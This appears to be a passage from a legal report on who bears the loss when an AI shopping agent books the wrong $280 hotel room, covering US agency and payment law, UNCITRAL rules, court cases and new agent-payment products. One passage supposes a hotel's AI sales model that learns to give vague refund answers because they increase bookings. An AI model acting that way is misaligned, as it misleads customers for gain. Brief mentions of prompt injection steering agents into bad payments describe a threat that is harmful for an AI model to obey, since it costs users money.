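Agency law covers people who act for others, such as an assistant who books travel for a manager. US courts often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law. It defines agency as a relationship of trust that arises when the principal and the legal agent both agree that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

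A program is not a legal person, so it cannot enter an agency relationship. The Restatement's commentary therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool.

A manager's responsibility for what a human assistant does depends on the assistant's authority. The assistant has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the manager has said or done, that the manager wants them to do it. An assistant who was told to book a refundable room could not reasonably believe that the manager wanted a non-refundable one. But the hotel might still hold the manager to the booking through apparent authority, which applies when an outsider reasonably believes, from the manager's own words or conduct, that the assistant has authority. A manager who has let the assistant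 book rooms there for years has given the hotel good reason to believe this.

Neither actual nor apparent authority fits software well. Actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed, and the law does not recognize a program as having beliefs. Apparent authority is easier to adapt, because a user who gives an agent a payment token has arguably signalled to sellers that its purchases are genuine. If the program is only a tool, however, a court needs neither test, because the payment is the user's own act.

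The two approaches can lead to different results when the hotel knows about the limit. A hotel that has read "refundable rates only" cannot reasonably believe that an assistant has authority to book anything else. A user whose tool made the same booking would have to argue that there was a mistake, which is often harder to prove.

### The US statutes on electronic agents

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by a person. An AI shopping agent fits this definition. The official comments describe an electronic agent, despite its name, as a tool of the person who uses it.

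Under Section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also contract with a person. According to the comments, the intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine. The user therefore can't get out of the hotel booking just by showing that nobody intended that particular purchase.

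The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, but they also foresaw software that learns from experience and writes its own instructions. They left courts to interpret the definition once such software arrived.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly provides that a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain when an action is attributable, so the answer has to come from other law, such as UETA. Under UETA's section 9, a record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved by any means, including a security procedure. A valid key is therefore evidence that the user acted, but the user can rebut it with evidence of theft or forgery.

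UETA leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. If the agent accepted a page that described the room as non-refundable, the hotel has a good argument that the condition applies. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a new open standard that records these terms before the purchase and holds higher-risk choices until a person approves them. Such a record would often help the seller, because it proves what the agent accepted but not what the user wanted.

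### Which errors can a buyer undo?

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo some errors made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a traveller types 10 rooms instead of 1 on a hotel website that has no confirmation screen. The traveller can avoid the booking if they promptly report the error, return anything received and have not benefited from it. Sellers cannot remove this right by contract, but they can prevent it from arising by giving buyers a chance to correct errors. Someone who buys information, such as a weather forecast, may not qualify because they have already benefited by reading it.

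This right doesn't help a user whose own AI agent books the wrong room. The comments treat an electronic agent's error as a system error, usually governed by the parties' contract and the general law of mistake.

Section 10 might also help the user if both parties agreed to use a procedure that detects errors. If only one party follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose the hotel had agreed to check AP2 mandates but skipped a check that would have rejected a non-refundable rate. The user could argue that this rule lets them cancel the booking. But section 10 covers errors in transmissions between the parties, and a court might decide that an agent's bad choice is not such an error.

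### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. This one explicitly covers systems whose output is not fully predictable. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide. Article 7 sets out how to attribute an automated system's action:

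- If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies.
- Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected outcome is not enough, by itself, to defeat attribution.

The guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A court does not need to find that this person knew what the system was doing. For the hotel room, these factors point to the user. The answer is less clear when a shopping platform sets the agent's rules, ranks the hotels and earns a commission on each booking.

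Article 8 is an optional exception for unexpected actions. The seller cannot rely on the agent's action if two conditions are met:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The seller knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the agent offered $28,000 for a $280 room, both conditions would probably be met. The non-refundable booking is different because hotels sell such rooms every day and would have no reason to suspect an error. The exception also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders, so it could apply after a prompt injection. But the parties can agree to exclude it, and a seller could do so in the standard terms the agent accepts.

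The UN General Assembly recommended the model law to all countries in December 2024, but no country was known to have enacted it by early December 2026. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a separate template is meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL laws. Businesses can also put attribution rules in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting terms for this purpose, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

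### Quoine v B2C2: a price 250 times too high

The best-known court decision on mistakes by automated traders is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that needed almost no human involvement. In April 2017, Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems, which led to these events:

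1. Quoine's own pricing program malfunctioned, and few orders remained on the exchange.
2. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ETH could no longer repay it. It automatically placed orders to buy ETH for them at the best available price.
3. B2C2's software had too little market data to calculate a price, so it used a preset fallback of 10 bitcoin per ETH.
4. The exchange matched the orders in 13 trades.

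B2C2 sold about 309 ETH for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ETH, the ETH was worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if the other side actually knew about a mistake over an important term. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

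The four judges in the majority looked instead at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the software, had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect the company in unusual conditions. The majority also found that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won on the contract claim.

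Jonathan Mance dissented, describing computers as "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. That was easy to answer here, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the court should allow the reversal, since it would not harm any third party.

### Does the reasoning work for an AI model?

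B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The majority relied on this when they traced the price to Boonen. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own.

A developer trained the hotel agent's model, the agent provider's engineers connected it to booking sites, and the user typed a request. None of them chose the $280 room or set a rule that made it the only possible result.

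This matters less than it seems, because the majority's test concerns the party that wants to keep the benefit of the mistake, which in the hotel dispute is the hotel. If ordinary code runs the hotel's website, a court can ask what the code's programmers knew and intended. A page designed to make AI agents misread the cancellation terms could meet the test. The programmers would not need to foresee a particular booking, because the majority required only knowledge of the type of mistake.

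The test works badly if the hotel also sells through an AI model. Suppose the model has learned that vague answers about refunds lead to more bookings. If a human salesperson gave such answers knowingly, the hotel might lose the contract, but here no person planned it. The majority's timing rule helps a little, because if the manager reads complaints about the vague answers and leaves the model running, the hotel has relevant knowledge for later bookings.

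The majority also reasoned that the traders had accepted whatever their software did, at least within its programmed parameters. For a shopping agent, the closest equivalent to those parameters is the limits in its mandate. On that reading, a user who sets only a price cap of $300 accepts any room below that price and bears the risk that the agent chooses badly within the limit.

Mance's test is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require a programmer to have foreseen the error. It is the better choice for glaring mistakes, such as a price 250 times the market rate. It would not help a user whose agent booked an ordinary non-refundable room, since nothing about the booking would look wrong to a reasonable hotel manager.

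### Recent rulings on AI systems

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay compensation for negligent misrepresentation. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision is not a binding precedent and concerns a seller's software rather than a buyer's agent, but it shows that a company cannot easily blame its own AI system.

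A more important US case involves a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned a March order that had temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The dispute concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026).

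The ruling reported in PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) supports treating an agent as its user's tool, but it is narrower than the headline could suggest. It decided who enters a website, which does not settle who must pay for a mistaken purchase. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) described liability for harm to consumers as wide open. No reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to address whether an AI agent's purchase binds its user.

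### Tool, legal agent or legal person?

The statutes and cases so far mostly treat software as a tool of the person using it. The best argument for this approach is that the seller can rely on a purchase without investigating how the buyer's software works. The approach also prevents someone who benefits from automatic shopping from disowning the purchases that turn out badly.

The main objection is that a tool normally carries out a choice its user has made, while an AI agent makes many of the choices itself. In *Agentic commerce*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin asks whether attributing those choices to the user stretches the idea of intention too far. The article quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it would be a weak defense against a hotel, because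 contract law generally looks at what the other party could reasonably understand, and the hotel never saw the user's vague request.

Another theory applies agency law by analogy, without claiming that the program is a legal agent. A court could ask whether a reasonable human assistant with the same instructions would have thought the booking was allowed. The analogy is useful because agency law already has rules for delegated choices, including limits on authority and a duty of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent.

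The analogy between an AI agent and a human assistant fails when the agent exceeds its authority. A human assistant who books a room without authority may have to compensate the hotel personally, but a program has no money of its own. If the user is not responsible either, the hotel bears the loss unless it has a claim against the agent's provider.

The third theory would make the AI agent a legal person with its own assets, much as a company is separate from its owners. Its main advantage is that sellers would have a known fund to claim against. A seller could check that an agent had, say, 5,000 USDC or an insurance policy, and would not need to find the person behind the agent. The user's risk would also be limited to the money in the fund.

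But limiting claims to the agent's own funds would let users and providers keep the profits from risky agents while leaving too little money for claims. An agent with 50 USDC could agree to pay $280 for a hotel room, and the hotel could recover at most 50 USDC. Lawmakers could require a minimum fund, but they can instead require providers to carry insurance, without giving software legal status. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. A business can already limit its risk by forming a company that owns the wallet, which gives the agent a principal that courts know how to deal with.

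For contracts with sellers, the tool theory is the most practical of the three, as long as a seller cannot enforce a purchase that it knew, or should have known, was a mistake. It is less useful for disputes between the user and the provider, because the provider designed and often runs the tool.

### The contract with the seller and the claim against the provider

If the booking is attributed to the user, the hotel can keep the $280 under its contract with the user, but the user can still try to recover the loss from the agent provider. According to the guide to UNCITRAL's model law, attribution does not affect a user's claim against the company that offers the system as a service.

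The user's claim against the provider would depend on what the provider promised, whether it took reasonable care and whether its terms validly limit its liability. The user would also need evidence that the agent ignored an instruction, and the provider may hold most of that evidence.

A provider might be the user's legal agent, because a company can agree to act for someone even though its software cannot. The provider would then owe the user loyalty. If it steered the booking to a hotel that paid a higher commission, without the user's consent, the user could have a claim against the provider even though the contract with the hotel remained valid. Many providers would deny having agreed to act as the user's agent, but a court would look at how the service worked as well as at the provider's terms.

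The likely results for the $280 room under general US law are as follows:

| What went wrong | Does the booking bind the user? | Possible claim against the agent provider |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overlooked "refundable" in the user's chat | Probably | Failure to follow the instruction |
| The hotel received a mandate that required a refundable rate, but sold the room anyway | The user has a good argument that it does not | The same, if the hotel does not return the money |
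| The hotel's page falsely described the room as refundable | The user can probably cancel or claim compensation | Weak, if a careful person would also have believed the page |
| A stranger's review contained the false claim | Probably, if the hotel did not know | Failure to protect the agent from manipulation |
| A thief used the agent's key | Probably not | Poor security, if that is how the thief got the key |

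A refund through the payment system may not end the dispute with the hotel. If the booking binds the user, the hotel may still be able to sue the user for the $280 after the user's bank reverses the card payment.

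## Who bears the loss on bank and card payments in the United States?

If the user disputes the $280 hotel booking with a bank, the law that applies depends on the type of account used to pay. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts, while Regulation Z covers consumer credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states have enacted, covers most transfers that a business orders its bank to make. The laws behind these rules date from 1968 to 1989, long before AI agents.

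Card networks and agent providers add their own rules by contract. These rules can protect users more than the law requires, but they cannot take away a consumer's statutory rights.

### Debit cards and consumer bank transfers

Regulation E implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It limits how much a consumer can lose to an "unauthorized" transfer, which has to meet three conditions:

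- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

If a consumer gives someone an access device, such as a card or password, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop allowing them. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers, even if the person exceeds the authority given. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who does so.

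Goodwin reads this as covering AI agents. If the user gives an agent a debit card and the agent ignores the word "refundable", the law presumes that the user authorized the $280 payment. The usual caps on the user's losses apply only to unauthorized transfers. If an agent with the user's bank login spent $5,000 instead of $280, the user would bear the whole loss on this reading. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference, raises the concern that a shopping task could give software more access to an account than the purchase requires.

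The user has to notify the bank to end the exception; switching the agent off or complaining to its provider is not enough. If the agent has been using the ordinary card number, the bank may be unable to tell its purchases from the user's and may have to replace the card. A separate token for the agent is easier to cancel.

The exception does not protect a thief. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if someone obtained the access device through robbery or fraud, so a user who gave a bank login to a fake shopping agent would still have protection. The user's maximum loss then depends on how quickly they report the theft. If they report it within two business days of learning about it, they can lose at most $50. After that, the limit is:

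L = min($500, min($50, E) + S)

E is the total of unauthorized transfers up to the end of those two business days, and S is the total from then until the report. The bank can count S only if it proves that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers.

Suppose the user learns on Monday that a thief has copied the card details. The thief books a $280 room on Tuesday and another on Friday. If the user calls the bank on Wednesday, they lose at most $50, and the bank can block Friday's booking. If they wait until the following Monday, they can lose $330: $50 for Tuesday's booking and the full $280 for Friday's.

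The consumer also has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorized transfer on it. A consumer who misses this deadline can lose any amount the thief takes after the 60 days, again only if reporting on time would have prevented the loss. A consumer's carelessness does not raise the limits. In court, the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized.

After a report, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for many debit card purchases, if it provisionally returns the money.

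Regulation E gives no general right to reverse a payment because the purchase was disappointing. If the transfer was authorized and the bank moved the correct amount, a dispute about the room falls outside the regulation.

### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a company. An AI agent is neither, so it is unclear how the regulation's definition of an unauthorized transfer applies to transfers that an agent makes.

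The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear how the consumer rules apply when software does what a human third party used to do. It examined the problem in a January 2026 white paper written with the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The paper followed a fall 2025 symposium that, according to the association, included banks, technology firms, regulators and consumer advocates. Rep. Foster's office published similar remarks by Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, another banking group. She called on regulators and Congress to consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it had no authority to make, and who the "consumer" is in that situation.

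By definition, a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If no such person exists, the transfer doesn't meet the definition, even if the user successfully argues that the exception covers only access given to a person and that software isn't one.

The bank has two simpler arguments. It can say that the agent is the user's tool, so the user initiated the transfer. Or it can say that the agent's provider initiated the transfer, since a company counts as a person, and that the user gave the provider access. Either argument leaves the user with the loss from an ordinary mistake by the agent. The bank could also argue that the user benefited from the transfer, because they received a hotel booking.

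The question matters more when an outsider takes control of the agent, for example when a prompt injection makes it send $280 to a criminal. The user can argue that the criminal initiated the transfer through fraud and that the user never gave the criminal access. The bank can reply that the payment came from the agent, which had the user's permission to use the account. The regulation does not directly address this case. The user's argument seems stronger if the attacker chose the recipient and amount than if false text persuaded the agent to choose a worse hotel.

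An agent provider that offers electronic transfers without holding the consumer's account may also have to investigate errors and reimburse unauthorized transfers. Regulation E applies to such a provider if it issues the consumer a card or other means of access to the account and has no agreement with the bank that holds it. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025), a guide from a US law firm, tells developers to check these rules. A provider that only passes on a token issued under an agreement with the user's bank would probably fall outside them.

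### Credit cards

Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, credit card use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. This definition is narrower than Regulation E's, which refers only to actual authority, because it excludes uses made with apparent authority. The difference often has little effect, because both sets of rules make people liable when someone they trusted with a card exceeds their instructions.

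The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a case like this in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company leasing a jet gave its chief pilot a fuel card and permission to use it only for non-charter flights. He charged about $89,000 in fuel for charter flights. The company had to pay because, by giving him the card, it had led fuel sellers to believe he had authority to use it.

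Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. A hotel that receives a valid card token has little reason to suspect a problem, unless it also received a mandate that rules out the booking.

A user can also create apparent authority by failing to check statements. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an employee obtained a company card by fraud. The Second Circuit held that the company's failure to examine its statements could give the employee apparent authority for later charges. A user who lets an agent shop for months without looking at the bills could face the same argument.

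A cardholder can owe at most $50 for unauthorized use. For an online purchase made with only the card details, the cardholder usually owes nothing, because the issuer has not provided a way to identify the person using the card. The issuer has the burden of proving that the use was authorized.

Credit card users can also dispute an authorized purchase. Under Regulation Z, a billing error includes a charge for goods or services that the consumer did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin sees this as giving users more room to back out of an agent's purchase. The user must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days, and the user can withhold the disputed amount until then.

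In the hotel example, "as agreed" refers to the agreement with the hotel. If the page clearly described the room as non-refundable and the agent accepted those terms, the hotel has delivered what it promised. The user has a much better case if the page falsely described the room as refundable. The right also covers goods that the consumer's "designee" accepted or received, and a bank might argue that an agent is a designee.

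If an agent books a hotel in January for a stay in June, the 60-day period could end before the user learns that the hotel won't give a refund. Regulation Z has another remedy that can last longer. If the user tries in good faith to settle a dispute with the hotel and fails, the user can raise most claims against the hotel with the card issuer and refuse to pay the part of the charge still outstanding. The purchase must exceed $50 and have taken place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of the user's address. State law determines where an online purchase took place, so it can be hard to predict whether the purchase qualifies.

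The choice of card therefore affects the user's rights if the purchase goes wrong. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that 52% of consumers want to choose the payment method when an agent reaches checkout on a $300 purchase. If the agent picks the debit card on its own, the user loses the right to dispute the room charge under Regulation Z.

Companies have fewer rights on their cards than consumers do. The $50 limit applies to business cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. The rules on goods not delivered as agreed generally apply only to consumer credit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that a corporate card's limit can allow a purchase that the company never gave the agent permission to make. Financial technology firms are responding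 with cards restricted to a single transaction or a recurring budget. These cards reduce the amount at risk, but the bank cannot tell from a spending limit alone what the company wanted.

### Business transfers

Article 4A applies when a business instructs its bank to send money, for example by wire or ACH credit. Suppose an AI agent that books a company's travel has access to the company's bank account and orders a $280 transfer to a hotel. The company must bear the payment if it authorized the order or if agency law makes the order binding on it.

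The company may also have to bear a payment that nobody authorized. This happens if it agreed with its bank on a security procedure for checking orders, such as a password and a one-time code, and two conditions are met:

1. The procedure is a commercially reasonable way to prevent unauthorized orders.
2. The bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instructions from the company that restrict payments.

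Courts decide whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable by looking at the company's usual payments, what it asked the bank for, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks use. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), criminals used stolen credentials to order transfers of about $589,000. The bank's software flagged the payments as high risk, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings. The bank also asked security questions on practically every transfer, which gave password-stealing software more chances to record the answers. The First Circuit held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable.

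In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the Eighth Circuit held that a bank's business customer had to bear the loss after a thief sent $440,000 abroad. The bank had offered dual control, which requires a second user to approve each transfer, and the customer had declined it in writing.

A company takes the same risk if it turns off a second approval so that its agent can pay alone. It would need another safeguard that suits unattended payments, such as a written instruction that the bank send the agent's payments only to listed hotels and only up to $300. If the bank agrees and then makes an unauthorized $900 payment to an unlisted account, it cannot hold the company to the order just because the password was correct. The instruction would not stop a $280 payment for the wrong room at a listed hotel.

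The company can still shift the loss to the bank by proving that the unauthorized order had no link to people it had trusted with its payments, to its computer systems, or to information from a source it controlled. Article 4A counts access devices and software as information, so a key stolen from the company's server would leave the loss with the company. If the thief took the key from the agent provider, the company and the bank could dispute whether the company "controlled" that source.

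A separate rule for duplicate payments, excessive amounts and wrong recipients can cover software errors. The bank bears the loss if it and the company had agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors, the company followed it, and the bank would have caught the error if it had followed it too. Without such a procedure, a company whose agent pays $280 twice usually has to recover the second payment from the hotel.

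If the room was unsuitable, Article 4A does not give the company a right to reverse a valid payment. The company's other main remedies are contract claims against the hotel and the agent provider.

DLA Piper's *Emerging issues under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2025) describes how court action has blurred the line between the consumer and business rules. Consumer wires have traditionally fallen under Article 4A, but a federal judge in New York ruled in January 2025 that Regulation E could apply to the electronic order that starts one. When an agent sends a wire for a consumer, it could therefore be unclear both whether Regulation E applies and whether the consumer authorized the transfer.

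### Caps and deadlines

| | Consumer debit card or bank transfer | Consumer credit card | Business transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Regulation E | Regulation Z | UCC Article 4A |
| Customer's maximum loss if the payment was unauthorized | $50 with prompt notice, up to $500 after a delay, and no cap on later transfers if the customer misses the 60-day deadline | $50, and usually nothing for an online purchase made with card details alone | The full amount if the security rule applies and the company cannot prove the exception. Otherwise nothing |
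| Time to report | Two business days after learning of a theft for the lowest cap, and 60 days after the statement | 60 days after the statement for a billing error | One year to object, but no more than 90 days to keep a right to interest |
| Bank's deadline | 10 business days, or 45 to 90 days with a provisional refund | Two billing cycles, at most 90 days | No fixed investigation period |
| Right to dispute what the seller delivered | No general right | Yes | No |

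In an ACH debit, the seller pulls the money from the payer's account. The network's own rules generally give a consumer's bank 60 days to return an unauthorized debit, but a business's bank has only two banking days. A company that checks its agent's payments once a month would miss the two-day deadline.

### What the card networks add

Federal rules determine what a bank owes its cardholder, but a chargeback can move the loss to the hotel. The hotel can contest it with evidence such as its cancellation terms. If the banks cannot agree, the card network decides.

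Visa and Mastercard have dispute categories for fraud, services that never arrived, services that did not match their description, and refunds the seller should have made. These categories also cover debit cards, so a debit card user may get money back even when Regulation E provides no right to it. The usual time limit for a dispute is 120 days, which can run from the expected date of the service if it never arrived. If the hotel used an extra identity check such as 3-D Secure, the cost of fraud generally shifts from the hotel to the issuer.

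Both networks also promise consumers zero liability for unauthorized purchases, subject to conditions such as reasonable care and prompt reporting. In many theft cases, this removes the remaining $50 of the consumer's liability. These promises do not settle whether a bad purchase by an agent counts as unauthorized.

The card networks have begun to write rules for agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) discusses a framework that Visa released in April for automated purchases based on criteria set in advance. *Market Pulse*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells web agents, reports that Visa requires "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. It also reports that neither network's current guides contain a public dispute code specific to agents. An issuer would therefore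 have to handle a dispute over an agent's bad choice under a category designed for fraud or for a seller's failure.

The retention period may be too short for travel. If it starts on the order date, the confirmation of a January booking could be deleted before the guest arrives in June. TinyFish also points out that these records show what the companies processed but not why the agent chose it.

According to TinyFish, Visa's rules also make cardholders responsible for payments their agents initiate. TinyFish is a vendor, so its summary is weak evidence of the exact terms. The terms matter because a rule limited to purchases within the cardholder's instructions would change little, while one covering everything an agent does could also make cardholders responsible for purchases that broke those instructions.

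Visa describes its rulebook as governing the financial institutions that take part in its system, so even a broad rule would apply to a cardholder mainly through the issuer's card agreement. The rule could not make a consumer pay for a thief's purchases beyond the federal caps, because a consumer cannot sign away rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the Truth in Lending Act sets the maximum liability for unauthorized credit card use. It could have more effect on mistakes by a genuine agent, where the law already tends to favor the bank.

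Mastercard's agentic tokens give the bank better evidence of what the consumer permitted, but they do not by themselves move the loss to Mastercard or the agent provider. A bank that sees a valid token and a permission to spend $300 on hotels would have good grounds to treat the $280 booking as authorized.

Banks can also refuse some of these payments before any dispute arises. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents from shopping with credit card details that customers give them. Customers can still add Chase cards to OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, so the bank has not rejected agents altogether.

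### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

On 14 April 2026, American Express announced tools for developers and Agent Purchase Protection, which it called the first commitment of its kind in the industry. *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) describes the protection as a pledge to pay when agents go wrong. The pledge goes beyond the usual protection against theft because it could cover a genuine agent's mistakes.

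According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company will protect eligible customers from charges "related to AI agent error". The published conditions are fairly narrow, because the cardholder must authorize a registered agent and the agent must send American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent.

Whether American Express's protection applies depends on what counts as an error. If the recorded intent is "a refundable hotel room under $300" and the agent books a non-refundable room, American Express can see the mismatch. If the record contains only the price limit, the customer might still call the same booking a mistake, but it would match the recorded instructions. The protection therefore seems best suited to clear departures from recorded instructions, and less certain to cover poor choices within those instructions.

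American Express said on its website that it would offer the protection "in the future". The technical specification for registering agents was unfinished, and the list of registered agents had not been published. The promise shows that a card company is willing to accept this risk, but not that it has paid any customer.

American Express is well placed to make such a promise because it issues many of its own cards and runs the network. It can decide to absorb a loss itself, while Visa and Mastercard would first have to persuade thousands of banks to do so. It is unclear from the short description whether American Express would try to recover the money from the agent provider or the hotel.

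### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use it through dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean guide to the product's terms and help pages, reports that the wallet accepts credit cards but not debit cards. Consumer purchases therefore fall under Regulation Z, and users keep the right to dispute charges for services that a seller did not deliver as agreed.

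Before approving a purchase, the user sees a screen showing the seller, the items, the total, the card, the delivery details and the terms of any recurring payment. As Park explains, the approval covers only what appears on that screen. If an important detail changes before payment, the agent has to ask again. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user with a gift budget of about $100 approves a $66.30 order. That approval would not cover a different order for $90, even though it is also within budget.

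For the hotel room, this makes it fairly easy to show that the user approved $280 to this hotel. The record is less helpful if the screen shows the room type and price but not the cancellation terms. The bank could then prove that the user authorized the payment, but the user could still believe the room was refundable. If the agent switched rooms after the approval, the same record would support the user's dispute, although the hotel could still argue that it relied on a valid token.

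American Express calls ChatGPT Wallet the first integration of its agent payment tools. After a purchase, the seller handles cancellations and refunds and the card issuer handles disputes, as is traditional. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises that users keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example. OpenAI does not promise to cover every agent error.

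OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on launch day, place most of the responsibility on users, including for what their agents do and for transactions made on their behalf. Users must give suitable purchase guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. These terms would help OpenAI if a user demanded $280 from it, although other law could limit their effect.

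OpenAI's terms are a contract with the user, so they do not release the bank from its duties. A bank might cite them as evidence that the user gave the agent authority, but they cannot make a thief's purchase authorized. Users looking for a charge may also find that the last four digits on the hotel's receipt do not match those on their card, because the payment token has its own number.

OpenAI expects users to later delegate purchases within set limits. If they do, they will no longer approve each purchase, and that approval is the best evidence the current product creates. A dispute would again depend on how fully the user's instructions had been recorded.

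### Who loses the $280?

The table applies these rules to three versions of the booking. It assumes that the agent pays without the user approving the final purchase and that no special protection for agent errors applies. The table shows likely results, because no reported decision appears to settle these questions for AI agents.

| What happened | Consumer debit card | Consumer credit card | Business transfer |
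|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread accurate cancellation terms | The user, who gave the agent access to the account | Probably the user, because the agent had apparent authority and the hotel supplied the room it described | The business, because it authorized its agent to pay |
| The hotel's page falsely described the room as refundable | The user under Regulation E, but the hotel if a chargeback succeeds | Probably the hotel, because it did not honor the terms it advertised | The business at first, with a claim against the hotel |
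| A thief used the agent's credentials | The bank or the hotel, except for up to $50 if the user reports promptly | The issuer or the hotel, and usually none of it falls on the user | The business if the security rule applies and it cannot prove the exception. Otherwise the bank |

If the false claim came from a stranger's review instead of the hotel's page, the second case would look much more like the first. The hotel would have described its room accurately, so the user would have little basis for a dispute with it. The bank would see the same payment either way, and the user would need a copy of the page the agent read to show where the claim came from.

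## Can a stablecoin payment be reversed or reimbursed?

The user cannot cancel a stablecoin payment once the blockchain has confirmed it. When the agent's wallet sends 280 USDC to the hotel, the USDC contract lowers the wallet's balance and raises the hotel's. Sending the money back takes a new transfer signed with the hotel's key. A card network can take $280 back from a hotel because the banks on both sides have agreed to follow its rules, but no such agreement covers a stablecoin payment.

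Businesses can also struggle to recover stablecoin payments made by people. PYMNTS's *Getting Money Back Could Be Stablecoins’ Next Big Selling Point* (2026) describes a company that sends half a million dollars to an overseas supplier in seconds, and says a payer may have no clear way to get the money back after a fraud or a transfer to the wrong wallet address.

### Refunds, courts and wallet companies

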